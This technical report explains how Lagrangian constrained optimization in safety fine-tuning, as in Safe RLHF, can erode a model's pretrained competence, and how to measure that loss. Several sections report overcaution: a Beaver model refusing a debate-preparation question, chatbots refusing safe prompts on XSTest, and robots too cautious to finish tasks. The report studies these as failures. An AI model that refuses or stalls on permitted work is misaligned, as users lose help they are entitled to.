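# Why constrained optimization can destroy pretrained behavior during safety fine-tuning

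## Safety fine-tuning as a constrained problem

Safety fine-tuning is further training that makes an AI model less likely to cause harm. Developers use it on language models, so that a chatbot will not help someone build a weapon, and on robot controllers, so that an arm does not hit the person working beside it. They often treat the task as a constrained optimization problem, in which the goal is to make the model as useful as possible while keeping a measure of harm below a limit. Models can become much safer through this training, but some also get worse at tasks unrelated to harm. For example, a chatbot may refuse ordinary requests, or a robot may stop before reaching its goal. In this report, *pretrained competence* means what the model could do before safety fine-tuning, measured on tasks that the safety constraint is not meant to change.

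### How a text predictor becomes an assistant

In *pretraining*, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in an enormous body of text, mostly from the web. Most of the finished model's abilities depend on this stage, but the pretrained model is awkward to use. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example using the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". After pretraining alone, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B named George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and a convention on plant varieties. Tülu 3 405B, which had gone through the later stages of training, answered in two sentences.

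The first of those later stages is *instruction tuning*, which continues next-token prediction on example questions paired with good answers. OpenAI's InstructGPT (2022) used roughly 10,000 such examples. The next stage is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People compare responses to the same prompt and mark the better one. A second network, the *reward model*, is trained on these comparisons to give any response a single score. In safety work that score usually represents helpfulness. The language model then generates responses to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely.

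In reinforcement learning, the *policy* is the rule being trained, which assigns a probability to each possible action in each situation. For a chatbot, the situation is the prompt and the action is the whole response.

In classical reinforcement learning the policy begins with random weights and has nothing to lose. RLHF begins with a policy that is already good at a great many things, and it optimizes a score that only approximates what people want. If the optimizer chases that score too far, the policy drifts into text that scores well and serves users badly. The usual guard is a *KL penalty*, a charge for moving away from the *reference policy*, which is a frozen copy of the model as it stood when this training began:

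$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $y$ a response, $r$ the reward model's score, $\pi$ the policy and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the reference policy. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the average of $\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$ over responses sampled from $\pi$. A larger $\beta$ keeps the model closer to its starting point. In practice the optimizer computes this penalty on the training prompts, so it does not directly penalize drift on other prompts.

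### Adding a limit on harm

A single score has to cover both helpfulness and harmlessness, and the two can pull apart. Safe reinforcement learning, a field older than chatbots, keeps them separate. Its standard framework is the *constrained Markov decision process*. An ordinary Markov decision process describes an agent that observes a state $s_t$, takes an action $a_t$, collects a reward $r_t$ and moves to a new state, whose probabilities depend only on the current state and action. The constrained version adds a cost $c_t$ at each step and a *threshold* $d$ that the expected total cost must not exceed:

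$$\max_{\pi} J_R(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi)\le d,$$

$$J_R(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big],\qquad J_C(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\Big].$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later steps count for less. A policy is *feasible* if it meets the threshold, and a problem is feasible if such a policy exists.

For a robot, the sums run over a whole attempt at a task, and the cost might record collisions. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) describes SafeVLA, a method that uses this form, with a separate budget for each type of hazard, to fine-tune pretrained robot policies that take in camera images and spoken or written instructions. For a chatbot, the problem is simpler because one prompt and one response make a complete episode. There is no discounting, and the cost is a single number from a *cost model*, a learned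 scorer of how harmful a response is.

To solve the problem, practitioners usually fold the limit into the objective. The result is the *Lagrangian*:

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi,\lambda)=J_R(\pi)-\lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi)-d\big),\qquad \lambda\ge 0,$$

and the task becomes $\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\max_{\pi}\mathcal{L}(\pi,\lambda)$. Language-model versions generally subtract the KL penalty as well.

The new quantity $\lambda$ is the *multiplier*, an adjustable weight on the penalty for harm. At $\lambda=0$ harm carries no penalty. At $\lambda=5$, one extra unit of harm improves the objective only if it brings more than five units of reward. *CLAUSE* (2025), a paper on searching knowledge graphs within a budget, states as a proposition that, under standard regularity conditions, the optimal multiplier equals the extra reward that a slightly looser threshold would allow, per unit of loosening. So a very high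 multiplier at the solution means that the last increment of safety greatly reduces usefulness. During training, the multiplier's value depends on the updates so far and is not guaranteed to equal this rate.

Training alternates between two steps. With the multiplier held at $\lambda_k$, the policy improves against a combined score:

$$\pi_k \approx \arg\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\,(r_t-\lambda_k c_t)\Big].$$

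Then the multiplier responds to the cost that this policy incurs:

$$\lambda_{k+1}=\max\big\{0,\;\lambda_k+\alpha\,\big(J_C(\pi_k)-d\big)\big\}.$$

This second step is *dual ascent*, with step size $\alpha$. Suppose the threshold is 0, the step size 0.1 and the multiplier 1. If the measured cost is 2, the multiplier rises to 1.2. If the cost then falls to −1, the multiplier drops to 1.1. The multiplier accumulates violations over iterations, so its current value depends on the history of the run as well as on how harmful the policy is now (*CSPO*, 2026).

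### Safe RLHF, the founding language-model case

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, applied this scheme to language models. Their models are now small and old, and the experiments are mainly of historical interest, but the formulation is still in use. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) starts from the same objective. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats that objective as the standard constrained form of RLHF and takes its helpfulness and harm scores from the Safe RLHF team's released models.

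The team first separated the labels for helpfulness and harmlessness. Crowdworkers checked each question-answer pair against 14 categories of harm and marked it safe only if it raised no risk in any of them. They then ranked responses to the same prompt separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. A fluent, well-organized answer to a question about becoming a serial killer could therefore rank high for helpfulness and low for harmlessness. Separating the criteria also made the workers more consistent. They agreed with one another 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety, compared with 61.65% when they gave a single overall preference.

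A reward model learned from the helpfulness rankings. A cost model learned from the harmlessness rankings and the safety labels together, so that a score above zero means harmful. Dai and colleagues first wrote the goal in its strict form, with $R$ for the reward model's score and $C$ for the cost model's:

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}[R(y,x)]\quad\text{subject to}\quad C(y,x)\le 0\ \text{ for every prompt and response.}$$

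Reinforcement learning cannot easily enforce a constraint on every response, so training instead kept the average cost below an adjustable threshold. This allows some harmful responses as long as safer ones offset them. Training updated the multiplier with a normalized variant of the alternating scheme above.

The researchers started from a reproduction of Alpaca-7B, an instruction-tuned model with seven billion parameters, and ran the whole pipeline three times to produce Beaver-v1, Beaver-v2 and Beaver-v3. In each round, they gathered new responses and labels, trained new reward and cost models, and fine-tuned the policy. From the second round on, they also attacked the current model to find prompts that still drew harmful answers. They updated the reference policy every round, which matters for pretrained competence because the KL penalty in the third round measured distance from Beaver-v2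 and did not directly penalize earlier drift from Alpaca-7B.

Crowdworkers flagged 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's responses on the evaluation prompts as harmful, compared with 2.45% of Beaver-v3's. On the Elo scale, which converts head-to-head comparisons into ratings, human judges put Beaver-v3 about 364 points above Alpaca-7B for helpfulness and 238 points above it for harmlessness. This is evidence that a harm constraint need not make a model less useful. However, Alpaca-7B had never been through RLHF, so some of the helpfulness gain probably came from optimizing the reward model and would have occurred without the constraint.

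A simpler design drops the multiplier update and trains on $R-\nu C$ with a fixed weight $\nu$. Dai and colleagues tried seven values: 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100. GPT-4 compared each resulting model's answers with Alpaca-7B's. Weights of 5 and above overemphasized harmlessness and reduced helpfulness, 0.01 and 0.5 did the reverse, and 1 and 2 brought smaller improvements than Safe RLHF did. Some fixed weight might still have matched the adaptive multiplier, since the experiment tested nothing between 2 and 5 and relied on a language model as judge. The comparison is stronger evidence that a badly chosen weight can make the model less helpful. In robotics, *SafeDojo* (2026) raises the same objection to fixed weights and adds that they don't enforce an actual limit on $C$.

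The evaluation cannot show whether the Beaver models kept their general abilities. Judges rated helpfulness and harm on prompts from three sources: questions written for the 14 harm categories, open-source datasets held out of training, and a tenth of the prompts from each round of attacks. Dai and colleagues preferred this to traditional benchmarks, which in their view often miss how well a model fits human values. That is a fair reason to add such a test, but they reported no scores for mathematics, programming or factual knowledge before and after training. A model could have lost much of its ability in any of these areas without changing the published numbers.

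### Suppression, forgetting and excess caution

A drop in performance can mean that the model has lost an ability, or only that training has made it unlikely to use an ability it still has. The second, milder case is called *suppression*. *Over-refusal*, declining requests that are safe to answer, often looks like suppression. One exchange in the Safe RLHF appendix is a borderline case. Asked for the advantages of restricting access to education, Beaver-v2 listed arguments, while Beaver-v3 declined, saying that restriction contradicts the principle of equitable education. Dai and colleagues present the change as fixing a weakness, but a student preparing for a debate might see it as over-refusal, since the model from the previous round answered the question.

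*Forgetting* is the loss of the ability itself. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (Luo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) shows suppression and forgetting happening at different speeds in a small model pretrained on English and French and then fine-tuned on English alone. The model's French output collapsed well before the hundredth training step, but its internal representations of French sentences held up until after that point. The model recovered French immediately when the researchers put it back into the training data early, but relearned it much less readily once the representations had begun to decay.

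Suppression and forgetting also have different causes. In a companion experiment on an artificial grammar, Luo and colleagues varied the learning rate, which scales the size of each weight update. Cutting it to a third made suppression take about three times as long and forgetting about nine times as long. This is consistent with suppression coming from a steady push on the outputs, and forgetting from random noise that accumulates in the weights long after the outputs have settled. To check this, they changed the loss so that it stopped pushing once the unwanted tokens were rare enough, and the representations still decayed on the same schedule. This implies that a safety training run can keep doing damage after the behavior already looks right. These results come from supervised fine-tuning, and whether reinforcement learning under a constraint has the same two timescales is an open question.

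A characteristic loss in control tasks is *excess caution*, where the policy avoids so much risk that it no longer finishes the task. *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the example of a robot that should reach a rock but never gets there because its incentive to stay safe is too strong. Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) write in *SB-TRPO* that, for Lagrangian methods in general, small penalties tend to leave the policy unsafe, while large ones tend to make it so conservative that it completes few tasks.

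In *ShieldVLA*, Tayal and Nambi (2026) make the same complaint about fine-tuning pretrained robot policies, and blame a penalty on safety cost that applies throughout training, even in states where the robot is in no danger. Their alternative optimizes task reward alone wherever a learned safety estimate indicates that the robot can stay safe. Averaged over five environments, it cut cumulative safety cost by 57% relative to SafeVLA and raised the task success rate by 0.13. The improvement in both measures suggests that the caution was not necessary for safety.

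### Three suspects

If a model is less capable after constrained training, there are three possible causes to check first. The multiplier may have risen too high or stayed high too long, making small differences in cost outweigh large differences in usefulness. The cost model may be scoring harmless answers as harmful, so that even a perfectly tuned multiplier enforces the wrong limit. There may also be *distribution shift*, a difference between the prompts, states or responses used in training and those that occur later. Safe RLHF drew its first-round prompts mainly from safety-related datasets. A policy that learns how often to refuse from such prompts may then refuse too many questions about cooking or tax forms.

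## What the exact solution would keep of the pretrained model

If a language model could assign any probabilities to its responses, and an optimizer could find the best ones exactly, the constrained problem would have a solution that fits on one line. Deriving it gives us a standard for judging real training runs.

### The best policy for a fixed multiplier

Take a single prompt and hold the multiplier at $\lambda$. Leaving out the threshold, which only adds a constant, the objective is

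$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,\big(r(y)-\lambda c(y)\big)\;-\;\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}.$$

Now build a candidate policy. Multiply each reference probability by an exponential factor, then divide by the total $Z_\lambda$ so that the probabilities add up to one:

$$\pi_\lambda(y)=\frac{1}{Z_\lambda}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(y)-\lambda c(y)}{\beta}\Big).$$

Solving this definition for $r-\lambda c$ and substituting the result into the objective turns it into

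$$\beta\log Z_\lambda\;-\;\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_\lambda).$$

The first term does not depend on $\pi$, and the second is zero when $\pi=\pi_\lambda$ and negative otherwise, so $\pi_\lambda$ is the unique best policy. Any other policy falls short by exactly $\beta$ times its divergence from $\pi_\lambda$. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) proves that any method with a comparable trade-off between reward and divergence ends up close to the closed-form optimum.

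The odds between two responses show what happens to the pretrained model:

$$\frac{\pi_\lambda(y_1)}{\pi_\lambda(y_2)}=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2)}\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{[r(y_1)-r(y_2)]-\lambda\,[c(y_1)-c(y_2)]}{\beta}\Big).$$

If two responses have equal reward and equal cost, the exponential is 1 and they keep the odds they had in the reference policy. For example, a model that preferred one of two equally good proofs by three to one will keep that preference. The constraint changes the probabilities of other responses but never reduces a positive probability to zero, because the exponential is always positive.

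On many prompts the constraint has no effect. If every plausible answer to a question about long division has the same cost, the factor $\exp(-\lambda c/\beta)$ is the same for each answer and cancels. The policy on that prompt is therefore the same as under reward-only training, however high the multiplier. Some errors in the cost model cancel in the same way. If it scores all answers to a cooking question half a point too high, their odds don't change at a given multiplier, but the average cost rises, which may raise the multiplier for every other prompt.

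The exact solution preserves the pretrained model's odds between two responses only if they have the same $r-\lambda c$. At $\beta=0.1$, a difference of one point multiplies the odds in favor of the higher-scoring response by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, so the other response keeps a nonzero probability but is almost never sampled.

For a robot, a formula of the same form applies at each step, but the exponent depends on an action's long-run reward or cost instead of one response's score. The optimizer therefore needs a *critic*, a network that predicts this reward or cost, and the critic's errors enter the exponent directly.

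### A prompt with three responses

In this example, a prompt has three possible responses and the KL weight is 1. The last three rows give the exact solution for three values of the multiplier.

| | Harmful answer | Safe helpful answer | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference probability | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Reward | 1 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Cost | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Policy at $\lambda=0$ | 68% | 28% | 4% |
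| Policy at $\lambda=1.85$ | 5% | 83% | 12% |
| Policy at $\lambda=10$ | under 0.001% | 87% | 13% |

With no multiplier, the exponential factors are 2.72, 2.23 and 1. Multiplying them by the reference probabilities gives 1.63, 0.67 and 0.10, and dividing these products by their sum gives the 68/28/4 split. The average cost is 0.36.

A threshold of −0.9 allows a harmful answer 5% of the time, since every cost is either 1 or −1. A multiplier of $\lambda$ scales the weight of the harmful answer by $e^{-\lambda}$ and the weights of both safe responses by $e^{\lambda}$, so the odds of a harmful answer against a safe one are $2.12\,e^{-2\lambda}$. These odds equal 5 to 95 when $\lambda$ is about 1.85.

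Refusals triple, from 4% to 12%, but a helpful answer is 6.7 times as likely as a refusal in both rows. The probability taken from the harmful answer went to the two safe responses in proportion to what they already had, so the higher refusal rate alone is not a sign of over-refusal. In the reference policy, a helpful answer was 3 times as likely as a refusal, and the reward accounts for the whole increase from 3 to 6.7.

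In the last row, a multiplier more than five times too high still leaves the odds at 6.7 to 1, because a multiplier acts only through differences in cost and the two safe responses have the same cost. If the cost model wrongly scored the helpful answer as more harmful than the refusal, the same multiplier would amplify that error.

### Strong duality and strict feasibility

The example found its multiplier by simple algebra. The general method uses the *dual function*, the highest value that the Lagrangian can reach at a given multiplier:

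$$D(\lambda)=\lambda d+\beta\;\mathbb{E}_x\big[\log Z_\lambda(x)\big].$$

For any feasible policy, the term $-\lambda(J_C-d)$ is zero or positive, so $D(\lambda)$ is an upper bound on the best value a feasible policy can achieve. In the three-response example, $D$ is 0.875 at $\lambda=0$, 0.088 at 1, −0.028 at 1.85 and 0.041 at 3. The 5/83/12 policy has an expected reward of 0.711 and a divergence of 0.739 from the reference policy, so its objective is −0.028, which is both the best feasible value and the lowest upper bound.

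This equality is called *strong duality*. It means that a fixed penalty can replace the constraint, so training once on $r-1.85c$ gives the same policy as solving the constrained problem. In the ideal case, then, some fixed weight would have matched Safe RLHF's adaptive multiplier.

Strong duality holds here because the problem is convex over probability distributions. Average reward and average cost are linear in the probabilities, and the KL penalty is convex. The usual proof also requires a *strictly feasible* policy, one whose average cost is strictly below the threshold.

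In the example, the lowest possible cost is −1. As the threshold approaches −1, each tenfold cut in the permitted rate of harm adds about 1.15 to the multiplier. At exactly −1, no policy has a cost below the threshold, and no finite multiplier is enough. At −1.1, no policy is feasible. The slope of $D$ is the threshold minus the average cost, so moving downhill on $D$ is the same as dual ascent. When the threshold is unreachable, the average cost always exceeds it, so the slope stays negative and the multiplier rises for as long as training continues.

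### What a network cannot represent

A real optimizer adjusts network weights, and the problem is not convex in those. Chen, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *ConstrainedSQL*, a paper on turning plain-language questions into database queries, bound the damage. Let $P^\star$ be the best value that the network can reach within the constraints, and $D^\star$ the lowest value of the network's own dual function. For a single constraint, their theorem reads

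$$0\;\le\;D^\star-P^\star\;\le\;\big(\beta+B+B\,\lambda^\star_\nu\big)\,\nu.$$

Here $B$ limits the size of the reward and constraint scores, and $\lambda^\star_\nu$ is the optimal multiplier for a slightly stricter threshold. The *parametrization gap* $\nu$ measures what the network cannot represent. For any policy and any prompt, some setting of the weights must match the policy's response probabilities and its divergence from the reference policy to within $\nu$. If $\nu$ is zero, the duality gap is also zero, even though the problem remains non-convex in the weights.

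The bound grows with the multiplier. With $B=1$, $\beta=0.1$ and $\nu=0.01$, it is about 0.03 at a multiplier of 1.85 and 0.21 at a multiplier of 20. A demanding threshold requires a larger multiplier, so it leaves more room for the network's limitations to matter. The theorem does not specify how large $\nu$ is for a particular transformer, and it could be large because it has to cover every conceivable policy.

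In practice, the gap need not be severe. Chen and colleagues trained models to write queries that return correct results while meeting each of five constraints, such as producing a query that runs, at least 95% of the time. Their seven-billion-parameter model correctly answered 85.2% of the development questions in the Spider benchmark, compared with 83.3% for their reproduction of an earlier reinforcement learning method with hand-designed rewards. The constraints did not stop the model from learning the task, though they concerned the form of the output rather than harm.

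A gap in the objective also does not measure damage on prompts outside the training set, which matters a great deal for pretrained competence. The closed-form solution sets the probabilities for each prompt separately, so it can remove a weapons recipe without affecting a chemistry lesson. In a network the two share weights, so removing the recipe can change the lesson too, and the KL penalty does not directly protect chemistry lessons that are missing from the training prompts.

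### Computing the multiplier before training

If the dual function has a closed form, a developer can find the multiplier without training any policy. *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) turns this into a two-stage procedure.

They first sampled 128 responses to each of 1,000 prompts from the reference policy, the same Alpaca-7B reproduction that Safe RLHF started from, and scored them with the Safe RLHF team's released reward and cost models. These scores are enough to estimate $Z_\lambda$, and therefore the dual function, for any multiplier. Minimizing the dual function is then a convex problem in one variable, and they could reuse the same scores for other thresholds and KL weights.

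The second stage trained the policy once, with the multiplier fixed, using *direct preference optimization*. This supervised method raises the probability of the better response in a pair relative to the worse one, measured against the reference policy. The combined score of reward and safety determined how likely each response was to be labeled the better one. At a KL weight of 0.1, each run took about 15 hours on a single graphics card.

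Huang and colleagues stated their threshold as a margin, the amount by which the trained model's average safety score must exceed the reference policy's. They could therefore compare the margin that the theory predicted for a multiplier with the margin that the trained model achieved:

| Multiplier | Predicted safety gain | Measured gain (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | −1.42 | −1.48 to −0.90 |
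| 0.35 | 0.09 | 0.02 to 0.67 |
| 0.50 | 1.20 | 1.24 to 1.91 |
| 0.75 | 2.82 | 2.49 to 3.07 |
| 0.90 | 3.47 | 3.61 to 4.14 |
| 1.13 | 4.24 | 3.89 to 4.38 |
| 1.25 | 4.54 | 4.10 to 4.67 |
| 2.00 | 5.39 | 5.00 to 5.39 |

Six of the eight predictions fall within the measured interval, counting the last, which is on its edge. The other two are slightly too low. This is a good result for a formula that uses no information about the network. In the first row, where the multiplier is 0.10, optimizing for helpfulness made the model less safe than it was at the start.

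Increasing the multiplier also has diminishing returns. Raising it from 0.50 to 1.25 increased predicted safety by 3.34 points, while raising it from 1.25 to 2.00 added only 0.85. In theory, the rate at which safety improves as the multiplier rises equals the variance of the safety score among the policy's responses to a prompt, averaged over prompts and divided by the KL weight. Once nearly all responses are safe, little variance remains, so raising the multiplier further improves safety only slightly.

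The results for helpfulness fit the ideal less well. GPT-4 Turbo compared the trained models' answers with the reference policy's on prompts testing general helpfulness, and models with larger multipliers tended to win less often. If the acceptable answers to such prompts all had equal cost, the multiplier would cancel and helpfulness would stay the same. The decline suggests that the cost model assigned different costs to harmless answers, or that changes learned on risky prompts spread to ordinary ones. The experiment does not show which explanation is correct. Even so, the method gave the best combination of helpfulness and safety among those the team compared, including the first Beaver model.

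Sampling can also distort the multiplier. The estimate stabilized with about 600 prompts, but it was too high with fewer than about 100 responses per prompt, especially for strict margins. This is probably because a strict margin depends on very safe responses that the reference policy seldom produces. A small sample misses many of them, and a larger multiplier is then needed to compensate.

Huang and colleagues also proved that if the scorers' errors in comparing pairs of responses are small on average, the loss in the objective is proportional to the reward model's error, and the shortfall in safety is proportional to the cost model's error. This offers limited reassurance to a developer worried about refusals, because the theorem assumes that the truly optimal policy still meets the safety constraint under the faulty cost model's scores. A cost model that scores many harmless answers as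 harmful can break this assumption, and then the guarantee on the objective no longer applies.

### Why the last model has to converge

Most constrained training alternates between policy updates and multiplier updates, as Safe RLHF did, instead of computing the multiplier in advance. This is meant to reach the same solution.

The standard guarantees for such methods apply to a *mixture policy*, which picks one of the intermediate models at random each time it is used, so a developer would have to keep them all. *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) points out that the constraint then holds only on average over the random picks, and that any single model may violate it badly.

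That average does not guarantee how any single checkpoint will behave, which matters to someone who ships only one. Suppose a run on the three-response example produces ten checkpoints, one of which gives the harmful answer half the time while the other nine never give it. The mixture is harmful 5% of the time and meets the threshold exactly, but someone who ships the harmful checkpoint gets ten times the permitted rate of harm. The average can also misrepresent competence. If half the checkpoints answer nearly everything and half refuse nearly everything, the mixture looks moderately helpful even though no single checkpoint is.

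The alternating updates can fail to converge even in very simple problems. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) gives the example of two players, one raising and the other lowering a quantity that is linear in each player's choice. In the simplest version, each player chooses a number and the quantity is their product. With a step size of 0.1, each round moves the pair about 0.5% farther from the solution, so after a thousand rounds their distance from it has grown about 145-fold. The KL penalty stabilizes the policy's side of the problem, but the Lagrangian remains linear in the multiplier, so the usual convergence proofs do not apply.

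Their remedy is an *optimistic* update. Each iteration first predicts where the policy and the multiplier are heading, then goes back and takes the real step using that prediction. If the optimizer can set response probabilities directly, the final policy and multiplier converge to the exact solution, and a combined measure of their error shrinks by at least a constant factor per iteration. For a neural network, they converge to a neighborhood of the best policy the network can represent. The size of that neighborhood depends on errors in estimating and computing the updates. The proof again needs a strictly feasible policy, along with bounded scores and a reference policy that gives every response some probability.

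Li and colleagues illustrate the difference with a problem that has two responses. The first earns a reward of 1 and the second earns 0, but the constraint allows the first at most 30% of the time. The reference policy already chooses the first exactly 30% of the time, so the correct solution is to leave the policy unchanged. Ordinary alternating updates still oscillated without converging, while the optimistic version converged. Since the reward, the constraint and the starting model were all correct, the optimizer alone caused the model to depart from its ideal behavior.

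Because the KL weight in this example is only 0.05, small errors in the multiplier change the policy a lot. The correct multiplier is 1. Under the closed-form policy, a multiplier of 0.9 would raise the probability of the first response from 30% to 76%, and a multiplier of 1.1 would cut it to about 5%. A developer who loosens the KL penalty to let the model learn faster also makes the model more sensitive to these errors.

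The team then trained Alpaca-7B with the same scorers as Huang and colleagues. The optimistic version satisfied the safety constraint and scored higher than the ordinary method on both reward and safety at evaluation. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because the team deliberately chose step sizes large enough to destabilize the ordinary method. The comparison therefore does not show how much a carefully tuned baseline would lose. The team also used a simpler algorithm than the one in their proof, applying the prediction only to the multiplier and keeping a standard policy update.

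Work on general constrained Markov decision processes has reached similar guarantees with other methods. Lu and colleagues add a bonus for randomness to the policy's objective and a term that pulls the multiplier toward zero. Given a well-solved starting point, their method needs on the order of $1/\epsilon^{3.5}$ policy-gradient evaluations, ignoring logarithmic factors, to bring the final policy within $\epsilon$ of the optimum, so halving the error takes about 11 times the work. The proofs cover small problems that fit in a table and certain simple function classes. The randomness bonus would also be a poor choice for fine-tuning, since it is equivalent to a KL penalty toward a policy that picks actions uniformly at random, and preserving pretrained competence requires a penalty toward the pretrained model.

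The same group's *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) instead adds a squared penalty on violations, and changes the multiplier only slightly when the policy satisfies a constraint comfortably. Its proof covers the final policy, which is valuable to someone who must deploy that policy, but on simulated robot tasks the method has so far performed only about as well as established, heavily engineered ones.

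None of these results shows how solving a correct harm constraint exactly could destroy pretrained competence. The damage has to come from the multiplier, the cost model, distribution shift, or an optimizer that never reaches the solution. These faults can compound, since a high multiplier magnifies every error in the cost.

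## Measuring competence before and after, and finding the cause of a loss

Different faults in constrained training can produce the same damage. If a chatbot starts refusing questions about tax forms, a developer can't identify the cause from the refusals alone. The developer needs a record of what the model could do before training and a comparison that changes one thing at a time. The frozen reference policy can still be tested after training, but it is better to choose the tests beforehand, because someone choosing them later could pick the ones on which the new model happens to do well.

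### What to record before training

Scores on a few standard benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions, can hold steady while other abilities decline. In *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model on legal data. Its scores rose by 0.4% on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, and by 0.7% on following instructions, but its performance across languages fell by 16.4%.

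Thede and colleagues draw their test suite from 28 existing benchmarks. It covers what a model can do when prompted well, what it does by default, and how reliably it follows instructions. Default behavior includes how often the model refuses harmless requests, how long its answers are, and how much it hedges. They report each result as a change from the starting model, averaged over three runs with different random seeds. The same tests suit safety fine-tuning, with extra weight on tasks far from safety, such as algebra, translation and programming. A harm constraint doesn't require a model to translate worse, so a drop in translation quality is a clear loss of pretrained competence.

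Response length matters most for *reasoning models*, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) built a dataset called DirectRefusal that pairs harmful questions with a refusal and one fixed thought, "I should not answer this question!" A model trained on it might also think too briefly about algebra problems and make avoidable mistakes. A model that becomes wordier can lose points too, because many evaluations cap the length of a response. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2026) set the cap at 5,000 tokens. Logging the length of each response and the share of responses that hit the cap would reveal both problems.

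Keeping the result for every question as well as the average also helps. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) counts the questions that go from right to wrong separately from those that go from wrong to right, and corrects both counts for guessing. The correction can be large. If a model guesses on 400 four-choice questions both before and after training, it will get about 100 right the first time and miss about 75 of those the second time, although it has lost nothing.

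Evaluations of a robot should record task success and safety separately. Suppose a robot arm completes the task in 80% of its attempts, and half of those completions involve a collision. After training, it completes the task in 40% of its attempts, all without a collision. The rate of safe success is 40% both times, so that rate alone would not show that the arm now completes the task half as often.

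### Safe prompts that look dangerous

Ordinary test questions rarely provoke a refusal, so they can miss over-refusal. The XSTest benchmark tests for it with 250 safe prompts that resemble dangerous ones, such as a question about how to kill a computer process, and includes 200 unsafe prompts for contrast. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) compares defenses against *jailbreaks*, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. With two of these defenses, the model refused fewer than 1% of ordinary science, mathematics and programming questions, but its refusal rate on XSTest rose by 8 and 16 percentage points.

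*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) notes that XSTest may have become too easy for the strongest models. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) introduces a newer benchmark, XSB, with 580 prompts and a companion set of multi-turn conversations. XSB counts partial refusals separately from full ones, which is useful because a model may learn to answer half of a question and decline the rest. Over-refusal tests also need unsafe prompts as a control, since a model that answers everything would otherwise get a perfect score. OR-Bench, another over-refusal benchmark, includes 600 toxic prompts for this reason.

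### Telling suppression from forgetting

The easiest check is to sample several responses to each prompt. If a model that used to solve a problem now does so only 5% of the time, a single response will usually be wrong, but 50 responses will include a correct one about 92% of the time. The starting model needs the same number of attempts. The answers also have to be hard to guess, because 50 attempts at a multiple-choice question will nearly always include the right letter.

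A developer can also rephrase the request, or ask outright for the missing behavior. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) applies this to several OpenAI models. GPT-5 was worse than the older GPT-4.1 at holding back unrequested advice. When instructed to reflect and validate, and to advise only on request, GPT-5 showed more restraint across 30 test scenarios, and judge models from different companies agreed on the direction of the change. GPT-5 therefore still had the ability, though the experiment cannot show what in its training suppressed it.

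A model may also still be able to interpret text of a kind it no longer produces. In their artificial-grammar experiment, Luo and colleagues removed half of the grammar's rules from the fine-tuning data. Long after the model had stopped using those rules in its output, it could still interpret them in its input and predict the next token almost as well as possible. A developer could similarly test a chatbot that refuses chemistry questions by showing it a chemistry passage and asking which of two summaries is accurate. For a robot, the developer could remove the hazard from the scene and see whether the arm completes the task.

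Brief retraining gives stronger evidence. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) taught a model to answer questions about invented people, then trained it on a new set of people. Accuracy on the original questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 steps. They then took one copy of the model from step 150 and another from the end of training on the new people, retrained each for one pass on half of the original questions, and tested it on the other half. Accuracy returned to nearly 100% for the first copy and 96% for the second. The retraining half contained none of the tested facts, so those facts must have survived in the weights.

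The result of retraining is harder to interpret for skills than for facts, since the model can learn a skill from scratch in the process. A useful control is to give the same retraining to a model that never had the skill and compare how quickly the two models improve.

The timing of a test also affects how much loss it shows. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model only on new facts. Its recall of one group of old facts collapsed, partly recovered even though those facts never reappeared in training, and then slowly declined. A single test at the lowest point would have overstated the permanent loss. Developers should therefore test several checkpoints, including some from well after the safety score has leveled off. For robots, they should also test during the first few updates, when an inaccurate critic can already ruin a pretrained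 policy.

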